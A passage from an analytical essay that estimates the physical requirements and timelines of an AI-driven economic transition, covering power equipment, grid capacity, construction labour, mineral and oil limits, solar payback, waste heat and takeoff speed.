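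*Thoughts on the AI buildout* makes the same argument for the whole industry. It estimates that the three largest turbine makers will sell about 100 GW over five years for $100 billion, while investing $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If buyers paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. The 100 GW estimate looks too low, since GE Vernova alone can make that much in five years, but a higher estimate would also increase the extra revenue.

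Full automation would deal with the shortage of skilled labour, and the returns Binder describes would remove most of manufacturers' doubt about demand. They would still have to build factories and get steel. That suggests output of power equipment would grow slowly for two or three years after AI could do nearly all work, then much faster.

### Ways round the grid

Some developers, including Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI, avoid the queue by generating their own power for large data centres. Small gas turbines arrive years sooner than large ones, and some builders buy refurbished jet engines. One engine from a wide-body aircraft can drive a generator of around 50 megawatts (MW), so a 1 GW site would need about twenty, plus spares. Small turbines generally burn more fuel for each unit of electricity, but fuel costs little compared with idle chips. The supply of old jet engines is limited,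 so they help individual sites more than they would help a worldwide expansion.

Solar panels avoid the turbine shortage. Because the sun shines for only part of the day, a 1 GW data centre running on solar alone would need 4 to 7 GW of panels and many batteries. If the panels turned to follow the sun, they would cover about 20,000 acres and take perhaps 30,000 workers to install. The energy entrepreneur Austin Vernon thinks that fixing the panels to the ground could reduce this to about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Each panel would produce less power, but panels are cheap compared with the time spent installing them.

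The cheapest option is to make better use of the existing grid. Most lines and power plants have spare capacity except during a few peaks each year. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the US grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres agreed to cut their power use for 0.25% of the time, or about 22 hours a year. These cuts would cost a 1 GW site only about $18 million a year in lost chip use, and batteries could supply some of the missing power.

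Flexible demand could supply 76 GW, nearly a quarter of the 320 GW, without new power stations. The data centres would still need transformers and local lines, and demand peaks in heatwaves and cold spells, when they might have to be cut off for many hours at a time. This spare capacity can be used only once, and *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that a fast AI expansion would use it up by about 2028.

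### Workers and the fastest builds

The 1.2 GW data centre at Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate project, has a workforce of over 5,000. At that ratio, 100 GW would take about 417,000 people, compared with 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in the United States.

This calculation assumes that all 100 GW is under construction at once, but crews can move from one site to the next. If each site takes two years and the world builds 320 GW evenly over five years, 128 GW is under construction at any time, which requires about 530,000 workers. That number is manageable worldwide, although it excludes the people who build the power stations. The tenfold case, 3,200 GW, would need over 5 million workers.

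Skilled workers are already hard to find. ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers* cites an Allianz estimate that the United States is short of 439,000 construction workers. ProLift has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells lifting and transport services to data centre projects, but turbine and transformer makers also complain of shortages. Robots could eventually fill the gap.

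The best-known fast build is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it took 122 days in 2024 to get the first 100,000 graphics processors running. It avoided the two slowest steps by moving into a disused appliance factory and using mobile gas turbines before the grid connection was ready. That first stage, at around 150 MW, was also less than a sixth the size of a 1 GW site. Colossus is therefore good evidence that fitting out an existing building can take months, but only weak evidence that anyone can build a large site from bare ground that quickly.

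Prefabrication might bring more sites closer to that speed. Builders now assemble each data centre on site from parts shipped separately. If factories delivered whole computing halls with racks, cooling and wiring already installed, crews would only have to connect them. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants a factory that can produce 1 GW of AI infrastructure a week. Even in the explosive-growth scenario in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the leading company doesn't reach that rate until 2036.

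### China and the United States

China added about 430 GW of generating capacity in 2024, by official figures, while the United States added just under 50 GW. The comparison exaggerates the gap because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run only part of the time.

Growth in electricity use is a better guide. China used about 630 terawatt-hours (TWh) more in 2024 than in 2023, an average of 72 GW. The US Energy Information Administration forecasts that American use will rise by 90 TWh in 2026, an average of 10 GW. At these rates, if nobody else used the added power, supplying 320 GW would take four and a half years in China and 31 years in the United States.

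The American figure mostly reflects weak demand in the past. US electricity use was nearly flat for two decades, so manufacturers had little reason to keep large turbine and transformer factories running. China has those factories, and it makes about 1,000 GW of solar panels a year, compared with 20 GW in the United States. Its state grid company can also send new supply where the government wants data centres, though chips are China's main weakness.

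In Binder's model, US electricity output doubles in 4.3 years if plants run the same hours as they do now. That would require adding an average of 112 GW of continuous supply each year, about one and a half times what China added in 2024. This may be possible under full automation, but it is far beyond what American industry could do now.

### Delays and opposition in 2026

The bank Goldman Sachs estimates that about 72% of planned data-centre capacity opened on time in the past, but it expects only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 to open on time. JPMorgan found in the summer of 2026 that builders hadn't started on about 60% of the capacity due in 2027. Construction takes at least 18 months, so hardly any of that 60% could open before 2028.

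Some of these projects were never likely to be built. Developers apply in several regions at once and build only where they get the best terms, much as power companies do in the grid queue. AI companies have announced 565 GW of projects in the United States, of which the real-estate economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh expects 180 GW to be built over the next decade. Cancelled plans are therefore weak evidence of a limit on construction. Delays to projects already under way are better evidence. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment among the causes of these delays.

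A Gallup poll found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centres, and several counties and states have proposed or passed bans. In Finland, Google halted work on two sites after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Plans for on-site power can be blocked too. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Oracle gave formal notice of possible delay or cancellation at its Project Jupiter in New Mexico after state regulators blocked the pipeline that would have supplied it with gas.

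Financing problems can also stop a project. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene data centre from 1.2 GW to 2.0 GW after long negotiations over funding and the timing of utility connections.

Political delays will remain even if more factories are built, because a developer who can outbid other customers for a turbine can't always win a county's consent with money. Developers can usually move to places that want the tax revenue, but moving takes time.

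### What 320 gigawatts would take

At 65 GW a year, the world's gas-turbine makers would take about five years to produce 320 GW. If replacing each worker takes ten times as much compute, they would have to produce 3,200 GW, which would take nearly fifty years. These figures assume that every turbine goes to a data centre and that output never grows. The next table allows for growth in turbine output and adds solar power. Installers worldwide put up roughly 600 GW of solar panels in 2024. Each gigawatt of continuous supply requires 4 to 7 GW of panels, so that rate of installation would add 86 to 150 GW of continuous supply a year.

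| Source of new power | 320 GW | 3,200 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines, output constant | 4.9 years | 49 years |
| Gas turbines, output grows 7% a year (industry plans) | 4.3 years | 22 years |
| Gas turbines, output grows 22% a year (Doosan's plan) | 3.4 years | 12 years |
| Gas turbines, output grows 50% a year | 2.7 years | 7.5 years |
| Solar, at the 2024 pace | 2.1 to 3.7 years | 21 to 37 years |

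Faster growth in turbine output saves about two years in the central case but four decades in the tenfold case. Solar is already the larger source, even after adjusting for output, though the table's figures depend on battery makers keeping up.

Real projects would take longer than these totals, because customers have already bought several years of turbine production. Data-centre owners would have to outbid them or wait. An automated economy would also need electricity for its steelworks and robots, not only for its chips.

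But companies are already building some of this supply, before AI can do nearly all work. Wood Mackenzie expects US data-centre capacity to grow from about 24 GW in 2026 to 110 GW in 2030, according to the American Public Power Association. That would be about a third of the 320 GW if the sites ran at full power all the time. They probably won't, since in the same forecast their yearly consumption rises by a little over 400 TWh, an average of 46 GW from 86 GW of new capacity.

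The International Energy Agency's April 2025 projection is lower. It has all the world's data centres using about 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, or 108 GW on average, much of it for ordinary computing. If capable AI arrived in 2030, most of the power needed for the central case would still have to be built. At the 2024 pace of solar installation, the world could add it in roughly two to four years. In the tenfold case, the power alone would take more than twenty years unless turbine and panel makers expanded much faster than they now plan.

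## Whether minerals, fuel or heat would stop growth first

Machines directed by AI would supply half of all output once an automated sector had grown as large as today's whole economy. The transition may therefore need total output only to double, and no natural limit rules that out. Oil is the nearest limit, because an economy that relied on it as much as today's would exhaust it after growing two and a half to four times. Copper and waste heat would start to matter at roughly 7 and 25 times the present size. Time is the more immediate problem, since mines take years to open and solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

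### Poorer ores

Miners take the richest ore first, so growth pushes them towards poorer deposits. Copper ore averaged about 2% metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5% now. Halving the metal content doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of copper, and roughly doubles the equipment it needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule to estimate how much more capital mining would need per tonne of metal in a larger economy.

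| Capital per tonne, compared with today | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, used in heat-resistant magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

These increases hardly affect growth. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines all needed twice as much capital, the maximum self-reproduction rate would fall from 0.788 a year to 0.786. If they needed twenty times as much, the rate would fall to 0.751. Binder points out that mining is only about 1% of output and that a fast-growing economy would mostly need steel, which comes from abundant ore.

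The US Geological Survey's latest summaries provide a check on his reserve figures. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, while resources also include deposits too costly to mine now. The table gives figures in millions of tonnes from *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026), *Zinc* (Tolcin, 2026) and *Lead* (Klochko, 2026).

| | Mined in 2025 | Reserves | Years at present output | Identified resources |
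|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 23 | 980 | 43 | 1,500 |
| Nickel | 3.9 | Over 140 | 36 | Over 350 |
| Lead | 4.5 | 95 | 21 | Over 2,000 |
| Zinc | 13 | 240 | 18 | 1,900 |

Binder's figures for copper and nickel match these closely. His appendix doesn't estimate extra capital for lead or zinc, although his main text includes them in a range of two to three times. This gap matters little because even a twentyfold increase has only a weak effect on growth. Short reserve lives are also weak evidence of scarcity, because companies have little reason to survey ore they won't mine for decades.

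Copper becomes more of a problem as the economy gets larger. People have mined about 800 million tonnes, and nearly all of it is still in use. If copper grew in step with other capital, an economy five times the present size would need another 3,200 million tonnes, and one ten times the size would need another 7,200 million. Flanagan reports 1,500 million tonnes in identified deposits and an estimated 3,500 million in undiscovered ones, which together would support an economy about seven times the present size. (Binder gives identified resources as 2,100 million tonnes, but that figure includes 600 million already mined.) Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

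Aluminium could replace most of the copper, so the copper ceiling applies only to an economy that doesn't make the switch. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper wire to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger.

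### Opening enough mines

A large mineral deposit supplies nothing until someone builds a mine on it. The 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year add about 3% to the copper already in use, which is enough for an economy growing at its usual pace. Growth of 59% a year would require about 470 million tonnes a year, 20 times present output.

An automated economy could use less copper by not building houses or consumer goods. In the United States, electrical products and industrial machinery account for 30% of copper use, and building construction accounts for 42%. If the world's copper stock is split similarly, expanding the stock in electrical products and industrial machinery by 59% a year would require about 140 million tonnes a year, or six times present output. This estimate is rough because some of the construction copper is in factories.

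New mines have typically taken more than 15 years from discovery to first production. Exploration, feasibility studies, permits and financing take up most of that time, and construction usually takes two to four years. Kakula, a large copper deposit in the Democratic Republic of Congo, went from discovery in 2016 to production in 2021, but the Resolution deposit in Arizona, which geologists found in 1995, still doesn't have a working mine.

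Binder does not model a separate construction lag for mines, but his results allow a rough estimate of its effect. A mine that takes four years to build has an effective lag of about two years. At 59% growth, that lag is equivalent to multiplying the mine's capital cost by e^(0.59 × 2), or 3.3. According to his sensitivity figures, doubling the capital for all metal and mineral mines except coal lowers the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, and a fivefold increase lowers it by about 0.07. A four-year build would lower growth by an amount between these two, so he is right that slow mine construction would have only a small effect on an economy already growing at its maximum rate.

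The early years are harder, because the economy would need several times as many mines as it has. A sixfold increase would take at least one round of construction, which lasts two to four years, even if companies started building every mine at once on deposits they had already explored. Doubling the power supply would take about as long, so the two delays would largely overlap.

Permits could make the delay much longer. With output growing at 59% a year and three years of construction, companies would always need about five times present capacity under construction. If permits added seven years, they would need 364 times present capacity awaiting permits or under construction. No mining company plans on that scale, so growth this fast would require much quicker approval. Some governments are making approval harder. Stewart reports that in 2025 the Philippine province of Palawan announced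 a 50-year ban on new mining permits.

### When oil runs short

People can still reuse most of the copper they have mined, but they have burned most of the oil they have extracted. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world has extracted 1,572 billion barrels of oil and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly 500 billion barrels went into building today's factories, roads and other capital.

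The post's main text concludes that a fourfold expansion would largely exhaust oil reserves, while its appendix puts the limit at about twofold. The difference depends on whether the calculation includes oil burned in vehicles and furnaces during the expansion. Building three more economies' worth of capital at 500 billion barrels each would alone use all 1,500 billion barrels of reserves, which gives the fourfold figure. Adding the oil burned in vehicles and furnaces raises the total to between 700 and 1,000 billion barrels for each additional economy, so the reserves would support growth to between 2.5 and 3.1 times the present size.

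The rate of oil production would become a problem sooner. Doubling the world's capital in four years would take 175 to 250 billion barrels a year, about five to seven times the present rate of 100 million barrels a day. Binder's supply curve becomes steep above 110 million barrels a day, because producers must turn to oil sands and Arctic fields. An economy growing that fast would have to replace much of its oil use during the first doubling. The estimate assumes new capital needs as much oil as existing capital, which is probably too pessimistic for machines that can run on electricity.

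Other fossil fuels would last longer. The world has used about 150 trillion cubic metres of natural gas and could extract another 790 trillion. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would need about 675 trillion. Coal could support an even larger expansion, so climate policy is likely to restrict its use before supply does.

### The climate choice

It would be physically possible to burn fossil fuels throughout the transition, but most of the warming would come afterwards. People now emit about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. If emissions rose in step with an economy growing at 79% a year, a tenfold expansion would release about 430 billion tonnes and cause about 0.2°C of warming. Each further year at that level would add another 0.17°C, or 1.7°C if emissions reached a hundred times today's.

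Governments would therefore have to decide whether to end fossil fuel use before the damage became severe. Binder estimates how ending it would affect growth by modelling an economy that uses only electric equipment, with a separate calculation for each technology that could supply all the power. Electric motors waste less energy than engines, so one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, but electricity demand still rises by 42%. The table gives maximum annual growth rates if plants run around the clock, using US government laboratory projections of energy costs.

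| Energy costs as of | Nuclear | Wind | Solar with four-hour batteries | Solar without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2030 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 2035 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The economy grows at 0.79 a year if it keeps using fossil fuels at present extraction costs, and at 0.58 if oil and gas need five times as much capital. At the costs projected for 2030, the economy doubles in 0.9 years with fossil fuels, 1.4 years with nuclear power, and 1.5 years with solar and batteries.

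These comparisons leave out long-distance transmission and backup supply. A real grid would also mix technologies, which could reduce its need for batteries because the wind often blows at night. The nuclear figure looks optimistic for the early years because it doesn't include reactor construction time.

Electrification lowers Binder's main growth estimate more than his summary suggests. His estimate of 0.59 a year allows for cleaner energy only by doubling the capital used in mining and fuel, which leaves growth at 0.70 before construction lags. His detailed calculation for solar and batteries gives 0.45 before lags. Applying the same lags reduces that to about 0.40, so the economy would double every 1.7 years instead of every 1.2, and a hundredfold expansion would take 11.5 years instead of 7.8.

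The choice would lengthen each doubling by about six months. That delay would matter to a government in a military race, but it is small compared with the decades that separate the main forecasts.

### Energy payback time

Electrification slows growth because a solar power station takes a lot of energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy used to build it. For example, a panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would have a payback time of ten days.

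This sets a limit on how fast the energy supply can grow from its own output. Let P be the power a group of panels produces and T their payback time in years. Each additional watt of output costs T watt-years of energy to build. If all the energy goes into making more panels, then

dP/dt = P/T

The solution is P(t) = P(0)·e^(t/T), so the growth rate can't exceed 1/T and the doubling time can't be shorter than 0.69T. The supply can double slightly before the first panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them, because the new panels also start producing. If only a fraction f of the energy goes into making panels, the maximum growth rate falls to f/T.

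Today's silicon panels in large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, according to Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. They could double in number every eight months if all their electricity went into making more panels. If half the electricity ran factories, robots and computers instead, doubling would take at least 1.4 years.

Binder gets a longer payback time of 1.57 years when he calculates it from the US industry accounts, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy in that calculation grows at 0.48, because it also needs electricity for other work. The same economy could grow at 1.15 a year with its present energy sources. (Both rates are for an economy that no longer spends anything on offices and other things only human workers need, and neither includes construction lags.)

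Existing power stations can supply the energy to make panels, which avoids the limit for a while. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20,000 gigawatts. If a tenth of that went into making panels with a one-year payback time, it would add 2,000 gigawatts of continuous supply each year. Making enough panels to supply the 320 gigawatts for Binder's AI workforce would take about two months of that energy. Panel factories couldn't expand nearly that fast, so the energy to make panels is unlikely to delay the start of the transition. Payback time would matter more after several doublings, when solar power had to supply most of the energy for its own expansion.

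### Solar panels built to last one year

Binder then asks how much better solar power could get. Most of the material in today's panels is there to protect them for about 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months would gain little from panels that last so long, so he designs a thin plastic panel that lasts a year. It uses perovskites, crystals that absorb sunlight in a layer less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

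With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, his system repays its energy in about ten days. The factories that make the parts add to this. When growth is faster, each factory has less time to spread the energy cost of its own construction over its output. The payback time therefore rises from T to T + gS, where S depends on how much energy it takes to build the factories. Since the growth rate is at most one divided by the payback time,

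g(T + gS) = 1

For this design, T is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. Solving the equation gives growth of 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. The doubling times for Binder's four designs all stay between about ten days and a month, even with twelve days of delay at every step in the supply chain.

These figures apply only to energy. If energy cost nothing, the growth rate of Binder's automated economy would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, and the economy would still take more than five months to double. Steelworks and machine tools would then limit growth. Better panels could recover the growth lost to electrification, but the economy couldn't double in weeks unless other industries improved as much.

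The design is also untested. Nobody makes these perovskite panels on a large scale, and Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's Claude. Factories already make iron and aluminium with about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so most of the improvement must come from using less material.

The materials would last for several doublings. A system large enough to supply all the world's present energy would need about 16 million tonnes of copper, less than is mined in a year. A 100 TW system would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, but seawater contains far more iodine, and Binder expects that panels could do without caesium. A 1,000 TW system would need almost as much copper as there is in present reserves.

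### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 20 TW, spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre. Reaching 1 watt per square metre would require 510 TW, or 25.5 times present use. Those roughly 4.7 doublings would take less than five years if energy use doubled every year and 108 years if it grew at 3% a year.

Heating of one watt per square metre is about a quarter of the heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It would eventually warm the planet by around 0.8°C, though the oceans would delay part of the warming. A tenfold expansion of today's energy use would cause less than half that warming. A hundredfold expansion would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, about as much as doubling carbon dioxide, even if none of the energy came from fossil fuels.

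The heat that solar power adds depends on the ground under the panels, which would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. Suppose a panel reflects 7% of the light and turns 20% into electricity. Of every 100 units of sunlight, it absorbs 93, all of which end up as heat, including the 20 units of electricity once people use them. Bright sand that reflects 35% would have absorbed 65 units without the panel, so the panel adds 28 units of heat, or 1.4 per unit of electricity. On darker ground that reflects 15%, it adds only 8 units, or 0.4 per unit.

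A nuclear power station releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity. An extra watt of heat per square metre would allow about 170 TW of nuclear electricity, 360 TW from solar panels on bright desert, or nearly 1,300 TW from panels on darker ground. Solar power therefore raises the limit but does not remove it, and panels add the most heat per unit of electricity in deserts, where developers often want to build.

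### Does thermodynamics rule out explosive growth?

Some critics think natural limits would prevent rapid growth altogether. The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, argues that AI can't avoid using energy to compute. Erasing information always releases some heat, and real computers release far more than the theoretical minimum. He expects more efficient chips to increase total energy use, because people will run more AI. He also doubts that AI could find the most efficient computer design, since it would have to analyse systems that include itself.

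The argument has no numbers, but it can be tested against present technology. Binder's central estimate of 320 gigawatts for the AI workforce is 1.6% of the energy the world uses now. If replacing each worker took ten times as much compute, the share would be 16%. Neither case requires chips more efficient than today's. Herrmann-Pillath's case would be much stronger if AI needed a hundred times the central estimate, or 1.6 times the world's current energy use.

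His ecological argument is harder to dismiss. He expects faster growth to shorten product cycles and increase the use of materials, so that the economy would reach the planet's limits sooner. The argument applies especially well to Binder's forecast, which is about physical output. But limits on the economy's size would stop growth only when the economy reached them. The table shows how long it would take to reach each limit if the economy kept its present mix of materials and energy.

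| Limit | Size of economy compared with today | Doubling every year | Growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil | 2.5 to 4 times | 1.3 to 2 years | 31 to 46 years |
| Copper, including undiscovered deposits | 7 times | 2.8 years | 65 years |
| Natural gas | 8 to 10 times | 3 to 3.3 years | 69 to 77 years |
| One watt per square metre of waste heat | 25.5 times | 4.7 years | 108 years |

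All of these limits come after the first doubling, by which time AI could already be doing most of the work. Substitutes could postpone the first three. The waste-heat limit depends on a chosen amount of warming and could be higher if people accepted more. Herrmann-Pillath is right that exponential growth in energy use can't continue for long. If energy use doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to match all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

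He also asks whether people need explosive growth, since software increasingly shapes what they want to buy. Voters who shared that doubt could choose to stop growth after a few doublings, long before it reached limits on heat or copper.

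## How a slow or fast takeoff changes the length of the transition

The length of the transition depends largely on how much people have already built when it begins, because shortages of copper or oil would not stop the economy from doubling. In a fast takeoff, AI might go from doing a fifth of office work to doing nearly everything within a year or two. The world would still have roughly today's chips, power stations and robots, so almost all the construction would remain to be done. In a slow takeoff, companies would spend years earning money from partly capable AI and investing it in data centres and factories, so less would remain to build once AI could do nearly all productive work. The transition would be shorter, although the whole change would finish later.

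### The same expansion with different starting dates

The formula for the length of the transition gives the size of this effect. Suppose capable AI arrives S years from now, and the stock of chips, power and robots grows at a continuous rate p until then. The early growth takes pS off the expansion still required, which leaves

T = L + (ln(M) − pS)/g

The table below counts from January 2027. Its dates illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. It assumes that:

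- The relevant capital must grow a hundredfold from its January 2027 level (M = 100).
- Capital grows 25% a year before capable AI arrives, except in the last row, where it grows 5%.
- Capital eventually grows 59% a year, Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests everything and has half-year construction lags.
- The initial delay L is three years after a one-year takeoff, because Binder's first doubling of electricity takes about three years longer than later ones. The delay falls to two years and then one if suppliers have had time to expand.

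| Length of takeoff | Capable AI arrives | Initial delay | Length of transition | Expansion complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | January 2028 | 3 years | 10.4 years | Mid-2038 |
| 5 years | January 2032 | 2 years | 7.7 years | Late 2039 |
| 10 years | January 2037 | 1 year | 4.6 years | Mid-2041 |
| 10 years, little early building | January 2037 | 3 years | 10.0 years | End of 2046 |

Each extra year of takeoff shortens the transition by about five months and postpones its end by about seven months, before counting the shorter initial delay. The last row shows that a slow takeoff shortens the transition only if someone builds in advance. If investors doubted that AI would ever do most work, they might wait, and a ten-year takeoff would then leave nearly as much to build as a one-year takeoff.

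Early building is also very uneven. If additions of AI chips keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world will have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s at the end of 2027. So even if the takeoff ended in early 2028, nearly half the chips that Binder's central case requires would already exist. By contrast, the largest turbine maker plans to expand by 11% a year, and robots capable of general work barely exist now and would still be scarce in early 2028.

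### How long takeoff might last

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated that takeoff would last about three years. He measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Cognitive tasks include the thinking in physical jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is.

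The model turns this into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for a fifth of them. Effective compute in the largest training run is

efficiency of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that the gap is 10,000-fold, from 10^32 to 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. The evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 100,000-fold. Comparing brain sizes with intelligence test scores suggests only 100-fold, but he describes that method as "extrapolating heroically". He considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

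He first estimates how long it would take to close the gap without any help from AI. Developers could cover one tenfold step by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. They would cover the other three at about 0.4 steps a year, so takeoff would last around eight years. A more detailed simulation of investment and bottlenecks gives 12 years.

AI's contribution to research then shortens the transition to five years. If AI does half the tasks in a research project, people can focus on the other half, which at least doubles the work done. Unlimited AI labour on its half could raise the gain to eightfold, based on Davidson's guess about how much the remaining human tasks would slow the project. Running the model 10,000 times with different inputs gives a median of about three years. Davidson's own estimate in 2023 also had a median of three years, with a 10% chance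 of more than 20 years.

Several of Davidson's inputs now look slow. He assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts efficiency gains at about threefold a year and growth in training compute at 4.5-fold a year. At those rates, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in three and a half years without any help from AI. But training compute can't grow that fast for long, because spending and power supply would have to keep pace.

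It is unclear whether the takeoff Davidson models has begun. It starts when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The survey doesn't settle the question, because Davidson's model concerns what AI could do and leaves out delays in using it.

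It also leaves out most of the construction, because Davidson's end point requires enough chips to run AI in place of every worker's thinking, but no new robots or factories. He makes what he calls a "wild guess" that unlimited AI working with today's machines and buildings would raise output about sixfold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only 19% from unlimited remote work. Davidson's figure is higher because he counts the thinking in every job and assumes, more than they do, that abundant work on one task can make up for scarcity elsewhere. If he is closer to the truth, AI could be contributing to most of the economy's output before anyone builds much, but if they are, nearly all the gains must wait for equipment.

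### Three feedback loops

AI can accelerate its own progress by improving software, chip designs or chip factories, and the delays are very different.

| What AI improves | How it helps | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | Gets more work from every chip already installed | Almost none for a change to code, three months or more for a large training run |
| Chip designs | Makes each new chip better, using existing fabs | Roughly two years |
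| Chip production | Adds fabs and the machines inside them | 2.25 to 3.5 years to build a fab, then one to two years to raise its yield |

A takeoff of a year or two would therefore have to come almost entirely from software. A company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software for this reason.

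Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines how growth is limited by the time one round of improvement takes, which it calls the generation time. Many models treat improvement as continuous, and in some, AI ability becomes infinite on a definite date. That can't happen if every round takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each round may multiply ability by more than the last.

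In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in which AIs do research on the computers they run on, and each round of research doubles the computers' speed. The first round takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so the computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no round can take less than six months, the computers after four years are only 16 times faster than at the start.

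Factories have the same problem. If each new generation of robot factories takes six months to build, engineers can apply what they learn from running one generation to the design of the next only twice a year, however clever they are.

Software progress may slow too, because good ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a number, r, to measure whether a growing AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of research. Once AI research is fully automated, progress accelerates if r is above one and fades if it is below. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

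Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas, and this might well be another obstacle to a software explosion. The limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they have to.

A software explosion would help most if each AI worker needed a lot of compute. If replacing a person takes a hundred times as much compute as Binder's central estimate, improving algorithms threefold a year would bring the requirement down to that estimate in 4.2 years. But better algorithms would not reduce the number of turbines, steelworks and robot bodies that an automated economy needs for physical production.

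### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines, to begin later than the explosion in AI ability, because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. They also expect it to be slower, because an operator can start millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

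People would still do the physical work at first. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone while an AI system watched, gave advice and coordinated the whole site. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Raising ordinary workers' productivity closer to that of the best workers would double output, managing firms to the standard of the best ones would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

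Tenfold is probably too high. With the same machines, quadrupling effective labour would raise output only about 2.5-fold if capital's share of income is a third, as it roughly is today. Binder's plant statistics suggest that better management would add 10% to 15%, rather than 200%. Together, these two effects would raise output a little under threefold. Even that would be an enormous boom, and it would need hardly any new equipment. It could start soon after a fast takeoff and supply the crews for the first automated factories, which would shorten the initial delay. But the transition would not be over, because people would still be doing the physical work.

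Autonomous factories come next, and Davidson and Hadshar think these could initially double in number about once a year. Much later, they expect very small machines to take over, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies, which have brains, in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest time in which machines might ever double.

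The biological comparison shows that matter can copy itself quickly when food is plentiful, but it is much weaker evidence that tiny machines could make turbines or roads. A hundredfold expansion takes fewer than seven doublings, so ordinary factories might finish the transition before anyone could build such machines.

### How learning would shorten the doublings

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it. If robots and their factories become half as expensive to build, the same output is enough to build twice as many, and the growth rate doubles if there are no lags. *The Industrial Explosion* collects studies with widely different estimates of how much manufacturers must produce to halve their costs.

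| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots (ARK Invest, without raw data) | 1 |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. The effect on a hundredfold expansion follows from the equation for construction lags. If costs halve every k doublings, productivity a rises in proportion to K^(1/k), where K is the capital stock relative to its starting level. The expansion then takes approximately

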